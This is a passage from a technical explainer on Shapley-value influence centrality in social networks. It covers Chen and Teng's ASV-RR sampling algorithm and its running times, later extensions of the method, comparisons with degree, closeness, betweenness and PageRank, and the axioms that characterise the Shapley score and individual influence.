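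They first checked how large ε could be in practice, using a network of 679 data-mining researchers with three different sets of transmission probabilities and a network of 29,357 users of Flixster, a film-rating site. They compared the scores of the top 50 nodes in each run with the scores from a reference run at ε = 0.01. With ε at 0.5 or below, the average relative error was at most 0.05 in every case. This is about a tenth of the guaranteed limit at ε = 0.5, although the errors for individual nodes could be larger than the average. The running time is proportional to 1/ε², so raising ε from 0.01 to 0.5 makes the algorithm 2,500 times faster.

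The table gives their running times on larger networks, with ε = 0.5, ℓ = 1 and k = 50.

| Network | Nodes | Transmission probabilities | Shapley scores | Individual influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flixster | 29,357 | learned from ratings | 25 s | 1.4 s |
| DBLP (co-authors) | 654,628 | degree rule | 838 s | 61 s |
| LiveJournal (bloggers) | 4,847,571 | degree rule | 8,296 s | 268 s |
| DBLP (co-authors) | 654,628 | PageRank-based | 594,752 s | 28 s |

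LiveJournal has 69 million directed edges, and computing its Shapley scores took about two hours and 20 minutes. The last row used probabilities based on PageRank, a measure that rates a node highly if other highly rated nodes link to it, so the higher-rated of two co-authors has more influence over the other. With these probabilities, computing the Shapley scores took almost seven days, although computing individual influence took less than half a minute.

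### Why overlap slows it down

With the PageRank-based probabilities, many DBLP authors can each reach the same very large group. They share the credit for reaching it, so the 50th-largest Shapley score is 5.10, while the 50th-largest individual influence is about 94,200.

With L = 5.10, the formula for t gives about 34 million sets for the second phase. To estimate individual influence, the algorithm replaces L in the formula with a lower bound on individual influence and needs only about 1,800 sets. The ratio of the two counts, about 18,500, is close to the ratio of the running times, about 20,900, because the program traces the same kind of set in both cases and takes a similar time for each one.

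Fewer sets would not be enough to rank these authors. The thousands of nodes in a large set all get the same tiny share, which does little to separate them. Small sets separate nodes better, because a node that is one of only two or three able to activate the root gets a large share. But any particular root comes up only once in about 650,000 sets, so a sample of 1,800 would miss nearly all of these cases.

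The formula can also give a far larger number of sets than necessary. In the connected network of 1,000 nodes from the previous section, where transmission is certain in both directions, every reverse reachable set is the whole network, so one set is enough to give each node its exact score of 1. But with ε = 0.5 and ℓ = 1, the algorithm would draw about 142,000 sets in its second phase. Sampling random orders, by contrast, works poorly on this network.

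When nothing transmits, sampling node orders is instead more accurate than sampling reverse reachable sets. Every order gives the exact scores, but each reverse reachable set contains only its root, so a node's estimated score depends on how often it happens to be picked as the root. Using every node as the root equally often removes this noise.

Chen and Teng also describe a variant whose running time does not depend on s or φₖ. Its first phase uses k = 1 and adds 1 for each member of a set instead of 1/|R|, so L becomes a lower bound on the largest individual influence. The expected running time falls to O(ℓ (m + n) log n / ε²), but the error bound rises to ε times the largest individual influence. On DBLP with PageRank-based probabilities, the largest individual influence is about 95,000 and the highest Shapley score is 10.3. With ε = 0.5, the guarantee would allow an error of about 47,500,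 which is too large to be useful for these scores.

### Which spreading models it covers

The method works for any model in which each node independently draws a random set of neighbours, any one of which can activate it. Kempe and colleagues call this the triggering model, which includes the independent cascade and linear threshold models.

Tracing back is especially simple in the linear threshold model. Each node picks at most one incoming edge, so the search follows a single chain. In the six-node graph with equal weights, suppose C is the root and picks B, and B picks D. D can pick only B or C, and both are already in the chain, so the search ends and B, C and D each get 1/3.

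Fixed thresholds do not fit this pattern. With k = 2, a1 and a2 together activate A, but neither does alone. A reverse reachable set for A that contained a1 would wrongly count a1 as sufficient by itself, and one that contained neither a1 nor a2 would miss the pair. Choosing the set at random does not help, because n × Pr(S contains a member of R) is always submodular and the threshold game is not. Chen and Teng leave efficient algorithms for general threshold models to future work. The one-round threshold game has an exact formula, and sampling random orders still works when spreading lasts more rounds.

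Other changes to the game are easier to handle. If a cascade stops after r steps, the search stops r steps back from the root. If people are weighted by importance, for example by how much they spend, the program picks roots with probability proportional to their weights and multiplies by the total weight instead of n.

### Extensions since 2017

Chen and colleagues extended ASV-RR to their cascade version of the fading game. The extension, ICE-RR, also records how many steps each member of R is from the root. For the chain D→B→C with root C and f(d) = 1/(1 + d), all three nodes share 1/3 equally, B and C share the next 1/6 equally, and C keeps the remaining 1/2, so C gets 0.694, B 0.194 and D 0.111. ICE-RR has the same bound on its running time as ASV-RR.

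The paper's formula for one special case, a game that counts only nodes exactly one step from the coalition, needs correcting. If d members of R are one step from the root, the printed formula gives each of them 1/d and every other node 0. These shares sum to 1, but they should sum to 0 because the coalition of all nodes is worth 0 in this game. Each of the d members should get 1/(d + 1), and the root should get −d/(d + 1), because it stops counting when it joins the coalition.

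The identity also extends to groups of nodes. In *Maximizing Influence-based Group Shapley Centrality*, Becker, D'Angelo and Gilbert (2020) consider an organisation that wants to add seeds to an unknown set of people who are already spreading the news. They treat the group as a single player. If R contains at least one member of the group, the group's share is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of nodes in R outside the group. In the three-node cascade with p = 0.6, the group of v and w scores 1.92, less than the sum of their separate scores, 2.08.

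Shen and colleagues adapted reverse reachable sets to their game, in which the only players are the influencers a company has already chosen. Because influence cannot pass through an influencer outside the coalition, a search can stop whenever it meets an influencer, and the influencers it finds share the credit for the root equally. Shen and colleagues report a running time nearly proportional to the number of edges. Their method scores only the chosen influencers, so it does not replace ASV-RR, which scores every node.

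They also showed where exact computation becomes hard in this version of the game. If the cascade stops after one step, an influencer gets credit for a person u by succeeding after all the influencers who joined earlier have failed. Computing that credit requires averaging the chance of those failures over every possible group of earlier influencers. Their algorithm avoids listing the groups by considering the influencers one at a time. If a new influencer s belongs to a group, that group's chance of failure is multiplied by 1 − p(s, u). Otherwise it stays the same. This gives exact scores in time proportional to the number of nodes times the cube of the number of influencers.

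Shen and colleagues prove that computing the exact scores is #P-hard when influence spreads for two or more steps. The expected number of people a given group activates within two steps can still be computed in polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from averaging over the coalitions.

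## How the ranking differs from degree, closeness, betweenness and PageRank

Analysts usually rank nodes by structural centralities, measures of importance computed from only the nodes and edges. The best known are degree, closeness, betweenness and PageRank. Their rankings nearly match the Shapley ranking on some networks and differ greatly from it on others.

### Four measures on the example graph

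*Performances and Correlations of Centrality Measures in Complex Networks* (Bi, Jiao and Zhou, 2025) gives the standard definitions of closeness and betweenness. It scales betweenness by network size, which doesn't affect the ranking.

- Closeness is the number of other nodes divided by the total distance to them.
- Betweenness is the number of pairs of other nodes whose shortest path runs through the node. If a pair has several shortest paths, the node gets the fraction of them that it lies on.

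A node's PageRank is the share of time a random walker spends there in the long run. At each step the walker follows a random edge or, with a fixed probability (0.15 here), jumps to a random node anywhere in the network. Multiplying PageRank by the number of nodes gives it an average of 1, like the Shapley score.

| Measure | A | B | C, D | a1, a2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
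| Total distance | 7 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Closeness | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.5 | 0.455 |
| Betweenness | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| PageRank × 6 | 1.542 | 1.391 | 0.946 | 0.587 |
| One-step Shapley score | 1.5 | 1.167 | 0.917 | 0.75 |

A and B each have three nodes at distance 1 and two at distance 2, so they tie on both degree and closeness. Their one-step scores differ by 1/3 because A is the only other node that reaches a1 and a2 in one step, while B's neighbours C and D can also reach each other.

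The edge C–D alone causes the gap. Without it, the graph would be symmetric, and A and B would both score 1.5. Their degrees and total distances would stay the same, because neither measure depends on edges between a node's neighbours. Betweenness does depend on them, and A leads by 7 pairs to 6 because it lies between a1 and a2, while B does not lie between C and D.

Michalak and colleagues make the same point with a network of 13 nodes, in which v1 and v2 both have degree 5 and share three neighbours. The other two neighbours of v1 are v4 and v5, which have no other connections, whereas every neighbour of v2 is also connected to at least one other node. In the one-step game, v1 therefore gets 1/2 for each of v4 and v5, while v2 gets at most 1/3 for each of the two neighbours it doesn't share with v1.

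The structural measures also produce different rankings in this network. Degree ranks v1 and v2 joint first, closeness ranks v8 first, and betweenness ranks v2 first. Betweenness and the one-step score both favoured A in the smaller graph, but here they rank v1 and v2 in opposite orders.

### The one-step score as a random walk

The one-step score is closely related to PageRank. Suppose one walker stands on every node. The walker at u either stays there or moves to one of u's neighbours, with all 1 + deg(u) options equally likely. Each of these nodes receives the walker with probability 1/(1 + deg(u)), which is also the node's share of the credit for u in the one-step game. The expected number of walkers at v after one step therefore equals v's one-step score. Equivalently, the score is n times the probability that a single walker starting at a random node is at v after one step. Letting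 walkers stay put is the same as giving every node a self-loop, an edge from the node to itself.

Chen and Teng doubt that PageRank suits the spread of influence, because random walks are conservative. A walker leaves one node when it moves to the next, whereas a person who passes on a message still has it. This objection does not apply to the walk above, because its walkers carry credit instead of the message. A walker takes each node's one unit of credit to whichever node influenced that node. In a directed graph the walkers therefore move against the edges. Chen and Teng likewise reverse the edges before computing PageRank on an influence network.

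The usual way to compute PageRank is to start with equal values and update them repeatedly. After the first update, PageRank times n is

0.15 + 0.85 × Σ 1/deg(u), summed over the neighbours u of v

On the example graph this gives 2.133 for A, 1.283 for B, 0.858 for C and D, and 0.433 for a1 and a2. The order is the same as for the one-step scores, but the values are more spread out, mainly because PageRank's walker can't stay at its current node.

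Further steps make the two walks less alike. After a second step of the walk with self-loops, A's value falls to 1.417 and B's rises to 1.278. In the long run the values become proportional to 1 + deg(v), so A and B tie at 1.333. Their one-step scores differ only because the walk stops after one step. PageRank keeps a small gap between A and B because of its random jumps. Without the jumps, it would become proportional to degree on this graph. *The Multiple Instances of Node Centrality* (2013) cites a result by Grolmusz that, on undirected graphs in general, PageRank is close but not identical to the degree distribution. The paper itself finds a strong rank correlation between the two measures.

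If every node has the same degree d, each receives 1 + d shares of 1/(1 + d), so all one-step scores are 1. PageRank also gives every node the same score, but betweenness may not. We can build an example from two groups of four nodes, with edges between all members of each group. We insert a new node into the middle of one edge in each group and join the two new nodes. All ten nodes now have degree 3 and a one-step score of 1, but the two new nodes have a betweenness of 20.3, their neighbours in the groups have 6, and the remaining nodes have 0.3.

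The nodes tie because the game has a short reach. In the distance game with a cut-off of 2, the joining nodes score 1.317, their neighbours 0.983 and the remaining nodes 0.858.

### Shapley scores that are structural measures

The one-step and distance scores depend only on the graph, so they are structural centralities, like degree and closeness. They differ from those measures in how they summarise the graph.

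Several of these games start from a familiar centrality and extend it to groups. In the one-step game, a single node is worth its degree plus 1, and the Shapley value corrects for overlap between nodes. The fading game does the same for closeness. Michalak and colleagues argue that when news is already spreading, a new spreader helps most if it is near people who are far from the current spreaders, which ordinary closeness doesn't measure. With f(d) = 1/(1 + d), A and B have equal closeness and are each worth 3.17 alone, but A has a higher Shapley score (1.111 versus 1.056) because its surroundings overlap less with those of other nodes.

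Tarkowski and colleagues also describe a Shapley version of betweenness, proposed by Szczepański and others in 2012, which takes the Shapley value of a game based on the betweenness of groups of nodes. In their examples of directed networks, nodes that are never intermediaries score 0 on both this measure and ordinary betweenness. Someone who starts many messages but relays none would therefore look unimportant on either measure. Using the Shapley value changes how credit is divided among nodes, but what they get credit for still depends on how the game is defined.

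### What transmission probabilities add

A cascade game can include information that is not in the graph. Suppose that a1 and a2 always persuade A, that A never persuades them, and that no other edge transmits anything. A, a1 and a2 then share the credit for A equally, and each of the other nodes gets full credit for itself. The scores are 1.333 for a1 and a2, 1 for B, C and D, and 0.333 for A. A comes last, although its degree, closeness, betweenness and PageRank on the original graph are unchanged.

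An approximation shows which features of the probabilities matter. If they are small, the reverse reachable set of a node rarely contains more than the node and one neighbour, who then split the credit equally. This gives

φ(v) ≈ 1 + ½ × (sum of v's outgoing probabilities − sum of v's incoming probabilities)

Under the degree rule, every node's incoming probabilities sum to 1. Only the outgoing sum varies, and for a node v it equals the sum of 1/deg(u) over v's neighbours u. The first PageRank update ranks nodes by the same sum. The approximation is fairly close even on the six-node graph, whose probabilities are not small. It gives 1.667 for A (exact score 1.535), 1.167 for B (1.233), 0.917 for C and D (0.956), and 0.667 for a1 and a2 (0.660). An analyst who takes probabilities from degrees can therefore expect a ranking that mostly reflects the graph's structure.

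Chen and Teng found this pattern in their network of 679 data-mining researchers, where an edge joins two coauthors. They computed Shapley scores with the degree rule, with probabilities based on PageRank, and with probabilities learned from data on the researchers' topics. The table lists the top five researchers by degree and by each set of scores.

| Degree | Shapley, degree rule | Shapley, PageRank-based | Shapley, learned from topics |
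|---|---|---|---|
| Philip S. Yu, 63 | Philip S. Yu, 5.43 | Philip S. Yu, 3.89 | Jiawei Han, 23.27 |
| Jiawei Han, 42 | Jiawei Han, 4.13 | Jiawei Han, 2.96 | Qiang Yang, 13.69 |
| Qiang Yang, 34 | Wei Wang, 3.96 | Christos Faloutsos, 2.64 | Christos Faloutsos, 10.92 |
| Christos Faloutsos, 33 | Christos Faloutsos, 3.83 | Heikki Mannila, 2.61 | Heikki Mannila, 10.40 |
| Heikki Mannila, 33 | Heikki Mannila, 3.48 | Wei Wang, 2.50 | Vipin Kumar, 7.99 |

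With either the degree rule or the PageRank-based probabilities, nine of the ten researchers with the highest Shapley scores are also in the top ten by degree. With the learned probabilities, only five are, and Yu, who has by far the most co-authors, drops out of the top ten. The learned probabilities also produce larger differences between researchers' scores. The average score is 1 in all three cases, but Han's score is more than 23 with the learned probabilities, while the highest score with the other two sets is 5.43.

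Chen and Teng infer that probabilities learned from real data may carry information that the graph lacks. That is plausible, but badly estimated probabilities would also move the ranking away from degree. Testing whether the new ranking is better would require comparing it with records of who influenced whom.

### Published rank correlations

No published study appears to report rank correlations between Shapley scores and the standard centralities over a large collection of networks. The closest is a study by Bi and colleagues, which compares 16 structural measures on 80 real networks but leaves out both the Shapley value and PageRank. It uses Kendall's tau, which subtracts the number of node pairs that two measures put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, then divides the result by the total number of pairs. Tied pairs count as neither. On the six-node graph, degree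 and the one-step score agree on 12 of the 15 pairs and the other three are ties, so tau is 0.8.

Across the 80 networks, the average tau between two measures was about 0.55. Without ties, this would mean they ordered about 78% of node pairs the same way. The correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.97. Degree belonged to a group of seven measures that correlated strongly with one another, and closeness to a separate group of four. Betweenness was among five measures that correlated only weakly with the rest. Since two structural measures can differ considerably, it is not unusual for a Shapley ranking to differ from one of them.

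One of the 16, leverage centrality, resembles the one-step score because it compares a node's degree with those of its neighbours:

(1/deg(v)) × Σ (deg(v) − deg(u))/(deg(v) + deg(u)), summed over the neighbours u of v

Leverage centrality gives A 0.333, B 0.133, C and D −0.1, and a1 and a2 −0.5, the same order as the one-step scores. Its average correlation with the other measures is below 0.4, but the one-step score probably has a higher correlation with degree. Leverage averages over neighbours, so a hub whose 100 neighbours have no other connections gets 0.98, and a similar hub with 10 neighbours gets 0.82. Their one-step scores are 50.0 and 5.1.

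Shen and colleagues ranked ten accounts by out-degree (number of outgoing edges), PageRank and Shapley value. These were the accounts with the highest out-degree in a Twitter network of 475 members of the US Congress, with probabilities learned from interactions such as retweets and mentions. Out-degree and the Shapley value order 36 of the 45 pairs of accounts the same way, a Kendall's tau of 0.6. PageRank and the Shapley value agree on only 27 pairs, a tau of 0.2.

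Steve Scalise's account had the highest Shapley score, 1.04, although it had 89 outgoing edges and Nancy Pelosi's had 210. Chuck Schumer's account was fourth by out-degree and third by PageRank but only seventh by Shapley score. Shen and colleagues say that Scalise ranked high because he reached people the other accounts did not cover well, and that Schumer ranked lower because his audience largely overlapped with theirs. The learned probabilities may also explain the differences, since an account with a few strong connections can overtake one with many weak ones, but the table can't be used to separate this effect from overlap.

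These correlations may not hold for whole networks. All ten accounts were near the top by out-degree, and a narrow range of degrees tends to weaken a correlation. The ten were also the only players in the game, so the scores measure what each added to the other nine.

Jain, Jaswani and colleagues (2020), in *Rumour Source Detection Using Game Theory*, compared top-ten lists instead of full rankings. They applied Michalak and colleagues' five games to networks of 143 Enron employees, the 77 characters of *Les Misérables* and 332 US airports, and compared the results with lists that earlier studies produced using standard centralities. They treated the nodes on those earlier lists as known to be influential. Overlap between the lists shows that the measures agree, but it can't show that either found the real sources of a rumour.

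### Choosing a measure for the question

Degree is a good guide to who will directly expose the most people. Bi and colleagues note that it is the best indicator of a single node's influence when a disease is barely infectious, because the infection then hardly gets beyond the first neighbours. It can also stand in for the one-step score if neighbours' degrees are similar across the network. To see why, write the score of a node with k neighbours as

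φ(v) = 1/(1 + k) + k × h

where h is the average of 1/(1 + deg(u)) over its neighbours. If h is about the same for every node, the score depends almost entirely on k. A's value of h is 0.417 and B's is 0.306, which accounts for the difference between them. In random graphs where every possible edge is equally likely, a node's own degree says little about its neighbours' degrees, and Dharmawan and colleagues found no clear winner there between choosing nodes by degree and by one-step score.

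The one-step score, like degree, takes time proportional to the size of the network, so there is little reason to choose degree for speed. Closeness and betweenness take longer, at O(nm) for n nodes and m edges.

Closeness is useful for finding one starting point from which news reaches everybody quickly. Suppose two hubs have three dependants each and a connector is joined to both hubs. The connector has the highest closeness of the nine nodes because everyone is within two steps of it. Its one-step score is only 0.733, compared with 2.033 for each hub and 0.7 for each dependant. If the hubs are likely to take part anyway, recruiting the connector adds little.

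Betweenness is the better choice for finding who passes things on, such as the person a disease must go through to get from one part of a community to another. But it rates nodes one at a time. Michalak and colleagues point out that in the 13-node network, vaccinating v6, v7 or v8 alone would not stop a disease from crossing between the two halves, but vaccinating all three would. The one-step score does not measure this joint effect either. Measuring it would require defining a coalition's worth as the number of infections prevented by vaccinating its members.

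PageRank is most useful when links are a sign of standing, so that a link from an important node should count for more than one from an obscure node. The one-step score does almost the opposite, because a neighbour with many connections adds less to a node's score than a neighbour with few.

The Shapley score suits a message that several people will start, when nobody yet knows who the other starters will be. If the analyst has only the graph, the one-step or distance score is enough. A cascade score is worth the extra work when there is good evidence about how strongly people influence one another in each direction. With equal probabilities in both directions, every node scores 1, so even degree is more informative. Chen and Teng defend this tie by arguing that such symmetry is unrealistic. They think the centre of a star seems important partly because it usually influences its neighbours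 more than they influence it. An analyst who agrees still has to estimate that difference, because an undirected graph does not contain it.

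## How the score differs from a node's own reach

A node's individual influence is the expected number of nodes it activates, including itself, when it is the only seed. Chen and Teng compare it with the Shapley score because both use the same spreading model and probabilities. Any difference between the two rankings therefore comes from the effect of seeding nodes in groups, which individual influence does not measure.

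The table gives both measures for the six-node graph under the degree rule.

| Node | Individual influence | Shapley score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.75 | 1.535 | 2.44 |
| B | 3.25 | 1.233 | 2.64 |
| C, D | 2.47 | 0.956 | 2.59 |
| a1, a2 | 1.92 | 0.660 | 2.90 |

Here the two measures rank the nodes in the same order. Each reverse reachable set R that contains a node v counts 1 towards v's individual influence but only 1/|R| towards its Shapley score, so the ratio of the first to the second is the harmonic mean of the sizes of the sets that contain v. This is roughly the number of nodes, including v, that could have activated a typical node that v reaches. The ratio is highest for a1 and a2, because A can activate both of them and everything they reach. If two nodes have similar individual influence but different ratios, the Shapley score can reverse their order, as it does in the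 three-node cascade for some probabilities.

### Five axioms for the Shapley score

Shapley's four conditions apply to cooperative games in general. Chen and Teng wanted axioms about influence, so they start from a fuller description of the spreading process, which gives the probability of each possible final set of active nodes for every seed set. They call a node a sink if it influences no other node.

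The Shapley score is provably the only measure that satisfies the five axioms below. The networks in the small cases consist of A with a1, a2, or both.

- Anonymity: renaming the nodes does not change their scores. If A activates a1 and a2 with equal probability and neither influences anyone, a1 and a2 must score the same.
- Normalisation: the scores sum to the number of nodes. If A always activates a1 and a2, the scores are 2, 1/2 and 1/2.
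- Independence of sinks: removing one sink does not change the score of another. If a2 leaves the network in the previous case, A falls from 2 to 1.5, but a1 stays at 1/2.
- Bayesian influence: if chance decides which of several processes takes place, a node's score is the average of its scores in them, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose A activates a1 with probability 0.3. A scores 1.5 when the attempt would succeed and 1 when it would fail, so its score is 1.15.
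- Bargaining with critical sets: suppose that a node v becomes active only if it is a seed or all r members of a "critical set" are seeds, and that there is no other influence. Then v scores r/(r + 1). If A needs both a1 and a2, it scores 2/3, which leaves 7/6 each for a1 and a2.

### Three axioms for individual influence

Individual influence is the only measure that satisfies three other axioms, one of which is also on the list above.

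- Bayesian influence: if A activates a1 with probability 0.3, its individual influence is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3.
- Uniform sinks: every sink scores 1. This applies to a1 whether A always activates it or never does.
- Critical nodes: a member of a critical set of two or more nodes scores 1. If the set has a single member, that node scores the number of nodes it activates, itself included. A scores 3 if it always activates a1 and a2, but if A needs both of them, a1 and a2 score 1 each.

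Individual influence also satisfies anonymity and independence of sinks. It fails normalisation, since the values in the first table sum to 15.8 instead of 6. Scaling them down to sum to 6 would break the Bayesian axiom. For example, in a network of only A and a1, where A activates a1 with probability 1/2, A's individual influence is 1.5 and a1's is 1, which scale to 1.2 and 0.8. But A's scaled value is 1.333 if the attempt always succeeds and 1 if it always fails, which average to 1.167 rather than 1.2.

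The two measures also differ when nodes must act together to activate another. If A becomes active only when both a1 and a2 are active, all three have an individual influence of 1, even though a1 and a2 can together activate A and A influences nobody. Chen and Teng conclude that individual influence is unsuitable for threshold models. The six-node graph supports this conclusion, because no node can activate another by itself in the one-round threshold game with k = 2. All six nodes therefore tie on individual influence, while their Shapley scores range from 0.667 to 1.167.

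### What uniqueness justifies

To prove uniqueness, Chen and Teng write each process as a list of probabilities. They show that every such list is a weighted sum, with possibly negative weights, of the lists for processes with a critical set. The other axioms fix the scores in those processes, and the Bayesian axiom then determines the scores in all the rest.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether only a1 or only a2 can activate A. A scores 1/2 in either case, so its overall score is 1/2. Now suppose the coin decides whether A needs both a1 and a2 or whether either is enough. In both set-ups, seeding just a1 or just a2 activates A with probability 1/2, and seeding both always activates it. The two set-ups are therefore the same process, and A must score 1/2 in the second one too. Since A scores 2/3 when it needs both, it must score 1/3 when either is enough.

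Uniqueness means that anyone who rejects the Shapley score must also reject at least one of the five axioms. The theorem also implies, in a result Chen and Teng call "amazing", that the score depends only on the expected number of active nodes, even though the axioms refer to full probability distributions. For example, A scores 1.5 whether it activates a1 and a2 together with probability 1/2 and otherwise neither, or always activates exactly one of them, chosen at random. Because the score doesn't distinguish these cases, an analyst who wants to avoid all-or-nothing outcomes needs a different measure.

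The Shapley score and individual influence are each the only measure that satisfies their own set of axioms, so uniqueness is not a reason to choose one over the other. Other measures may also be reasonable if an analyst can give up an axiom. For example, the Banzhaf index fails only normalisation and the bargaining axiom. When A becomes active only if both a1 and a2 are active, the index gives A 3/4 and a1 and a2 5/4 each, for a total of 3.25 rather than 3. This may not matter to an analyst who only wants to rank the nodes.

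Dharmawan and colleagues suggest comparing the Shapley value with other solutions from cooperative game theory, including the Banzhaf value and the core. The core is the set of divisions that give every coalition at least its worth, and it is often empty in spreading games. In the six-node graph, for example, the nodes' individual influences sum to 15.8, so no division of 6 can give every node at least its own influence.

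### Testing the bargaining axiom

The bargaining axiom is the easiest to dispute, but without it the scores would not have to differ. Chen and Teng show that a measure giving every node a score of 1 in every network satisfies the other four axioms.

They defend the value r/(r + 1) with John Nash's theory of bargaining. The critical set can activate all r + 1 nodes, while v can activate only itself. Each side starts with the credit that the other must concede. This is r for the set and 0 for v, because the set could have activated v anyway. One unit remains to be divided. Chen and Teng give v a bargaining weight of 1 and the set a weight of only 1/r, because its members have to cooperate. If x is the set's credit and y is v's, Nash's solution maximises

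(x − r)^(1/r) × y, subject to x + y = r + 1

This splits the remaining unit in proportion to the weights, so v gets r/(r + 1) and the set gets 1/(r + 1) in addition to its r.

| Size of critical set | Score of v | Score of each member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1.167 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.083 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 1.009 |

The result depends on the weights, and Nash's theory does not require a weight of 1/r. With equal weights, v would get 1/2 whatever the size of the set. The uniqueness proof would still work with 1/2 but would give a different measure. By the coin-toss argument, A would then score 1/2 whether it needs both a1 and a2 or only one of them.

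A's Shapley score is 2/3 if A needs both a1 and a2, and 1/3 if either is enough. This difference makes sense for a company that could recruit A directly. In the first case, the alternative to recruiting A is to recruit two other people. In the second, one other person will do, so recruiting A is less valuable.

The value r/(r + 1) also follows from random joining orders. Node v adds itself unless all r members of the set join before it, which happens with probability 1/(r + 1). The axiom is therefore more a statement of what the Shapley value gives in a simple case than an independent argument for using it. Readers who doubt that random orders suit their problem have little reason to accept the axiom.

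The bargaining argument also holds only if v could be a seed. If v is a celebrity whom the company can't recruit, v has nothing to bargain with, and the set should get the whole unit. Each member of a critical set of ten would then score 1.1 instead of 1.009.

### When influence is equally strong in both directions

If each edge in a cascade has the same probability in both directions, every node has a Shapley score of exactly 1, whatever the graph's shape and even if the probabilities differ between edges. The six-node graph with probability 0.5 on every edge is an example.

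| Node | Individual influence | Shapley score |
|---|---|---|
| B | 3.25 | 1 |
| A | 3.125 | 1 |
| C, D | 2.875 | 1 |
| a1, a2 | 2.3125 | 1 |

The proof uses the same argument that made sampling unnecessary for such networks. One coin toss per edge can decide whether influence passes in either direction, because only the end that becomes active first uses the edge. The edges whose tosses succeed divide the graph into connected pieces. When nodes join the seed set in random order, a node in a piece of s nodes adds s if it is the first of them to join and nothing otherwise. It is first with probability 1/s, so its expected contribution is 1 whatever the outcome of the tosses.

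Suppose only the links A–a1, B–C and B–D are live. The pieces are then {A, a1}, {B, C, D} and {a2}. If seeded alone, A reaches two nodes, B three and a2 one. But A is first in its piece half of the time, B a third of the time and a2 always, so each has an expected contribution of 1. A node's individual influence is the average size of its piece, while its Shapley score is the average of the product of that size and the node's chance of being first.

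Changing the number in the bargaining axiom would still leave all the nodes in a piece with equal scores, because they have the same influence on one another. Each node gains as much credit for the others' activation as it loses for its own.

Valuing some nodes more than others can break the tie. Chen and Teng extend their axioms to nodes with weights, such as the amount each customer spends. The first member of a piece to join then adds the total weight of the piece, so a node's score is the average weight of the nodes in its piece, averaged over the coin tosses. Nodes closely connected to big spenders score higher.

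A slight difference between the two directions of one edge can also produce a ranking. Suppose A activates B with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, while all other probabilities stay the same. A then scores 1.052, a1 and a2 score 1.023, C and D score 0.975, and B scores 0.952. B's individual influence is still 3.25, second only to A's 3.35, but B has the lowest Shapley score because A, a1 and a2 receive more of the credit for activating B and the nodes beyond it. An analyst working with nearly symmetric probabilities should therefore check whether the estimates are accurate enough to support the ranking.

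### Replaceable nodes

Chen and Teng interpret the Shapley score as a measure of how hard a node is to replace. They illustrate this with two separate connected groups, one of 10 nodes and one of 3, in which transmission is certain. Individual influence is 10 in the larger group and 3 in the smaller, but every node has a Shapley score of 1. A node in the larger group reaches more nodes but has nine possible replacements, compared with two in the smaller group. Chen and Teng argue that these two effects cancel out.

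A critic can answer that this doesn't help in choosing whom to inform first. A company with one free sample should give it to someone in the larger group, where word of it will reach ten people instead of three. Ranking people by individual influence leads to that choice, but the Shapley score is the same for all 13 people.

Each side is right about a different situation. The table shows how many nodes a new seed adds on average when some of the other 12 nodes, chosen at random, are already seeds.

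| Seeds already chosen | Added by a node in the group of 10 | Added by a node in the group of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.64 |

The larger group is better with no other seeds, the groups are equally good with one, and the smaller group is better with two or more. The Shapley score averages a node's marginal contribution over every number of earlier seeds from 0 to 12, all equally likely, and is 1 for both groups. An analyst who knows roughly how many other nodes will start should instead use the average for that number. Chen and Teng ask whether a measure between the two extremes might strike a better balance. One way to build such a measure would be to average only over small numbers of earlier seeds.

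They also defend the tie by arguing that symmetric influence is unrealistic. That is probably true of people, but less true of the data that analysts use. If an analyst gives every edge of a friendship network the same probability, every node has a Shapley score of 1, even though the nodes still differ in individual influence.

### The two rankings among 679 researchers

Chen and Teng computed both measures for their network of data-mining researchers, using three sets of transmission probabilities. For each set, the table compares the top ten researchers under each measure.

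| Probabilities | Names in both top tens | Only in the Shapley top ten | Only in the individual-influence top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree rule | 9 | C. Lee Giles | Ke Wang |
| PageRank-based | 7 | Christos Faloutsos, Heikki Mannila, Hiroshi Motoda | Jeffrey Xu Yu, Ke Wang, Hongjun Lu |
| Learned from topics | 10 | none | none |

With the learned probabilities, even the order of the first seven names is the same. The last three names appear in reverse order, but their individual influences differ by less than 2%, so the reversal means little. Chen and Teng conclude that a researcher with high individual influence usually has high marginal influence too.

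The ratio of a node's individual influence to its Shapley score helps explain why the two rankings agree more in some cases than in others. A higher ratio indicates more overlap with the reach of other nodes, which gives the rankings more room to differ. Jiawei Han, who leads both rankings with the learned probabilities, has a ratio of 51.01/23.27, or about 2.2, so the people Han reaches typically have few other possible sources. Philip S. Yu, the leader under the other two sets of probabilities, has a ratio of about 7.5 with the degree rule and 15.7 with the PageRank-based probabilities.

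Faloutsos is the clearest case. With the PageRank-based probabilities, he ranks third by Shapley score, at 2.64, but is not in the top ten by individual influence. His individual influence is therefore at most 30.16, the tenth-highest value, and the ratio of his influence to his Shapley score is at most 11.4. Qiang Yang ranks third by individual influence, at 40.98, but has a Shapley score of only 2.36 and a ratio of 17.4. Yang reaches more people, but Faloutsos has a higher Shapley score because fewer others could reach the people he reaches.

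The disagreement is far greater in the DBLP network with PageRank-based probabilities, where the overlap is large enough to slow ASV-RR down. The author with the highest Shapley score reaches about 77,000 people but ranks only about 68,000th by individual influence. The author with the highest individual influence has a Shapley score of 3.15, outside the top 2,100. With so much overlap, small differences in authors' reach are weak evidence of how much each would add to a group.

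### From critical sets to layered graphs

In 2018, Chen and colleagues replaced the critical sets with ordinary graphs. They called anonymity and Bayesian influence "principle axioms", which any good measure of influence should satisfy, and the others "choice axioms", which single out one measure.

*A Graph-Theoretical Basis of Stochastic-Cascading Network Influence* (Chen, Teng and Zhang, 2020), the journal version of this work, describes two "major limitations" of the original theory. First, the theory describes a process only by its seeds and final active nodes, so it can't support a measure that gives more weight to early activation than to late activation. Second, critical sets do not correspond to any ordinary graph.

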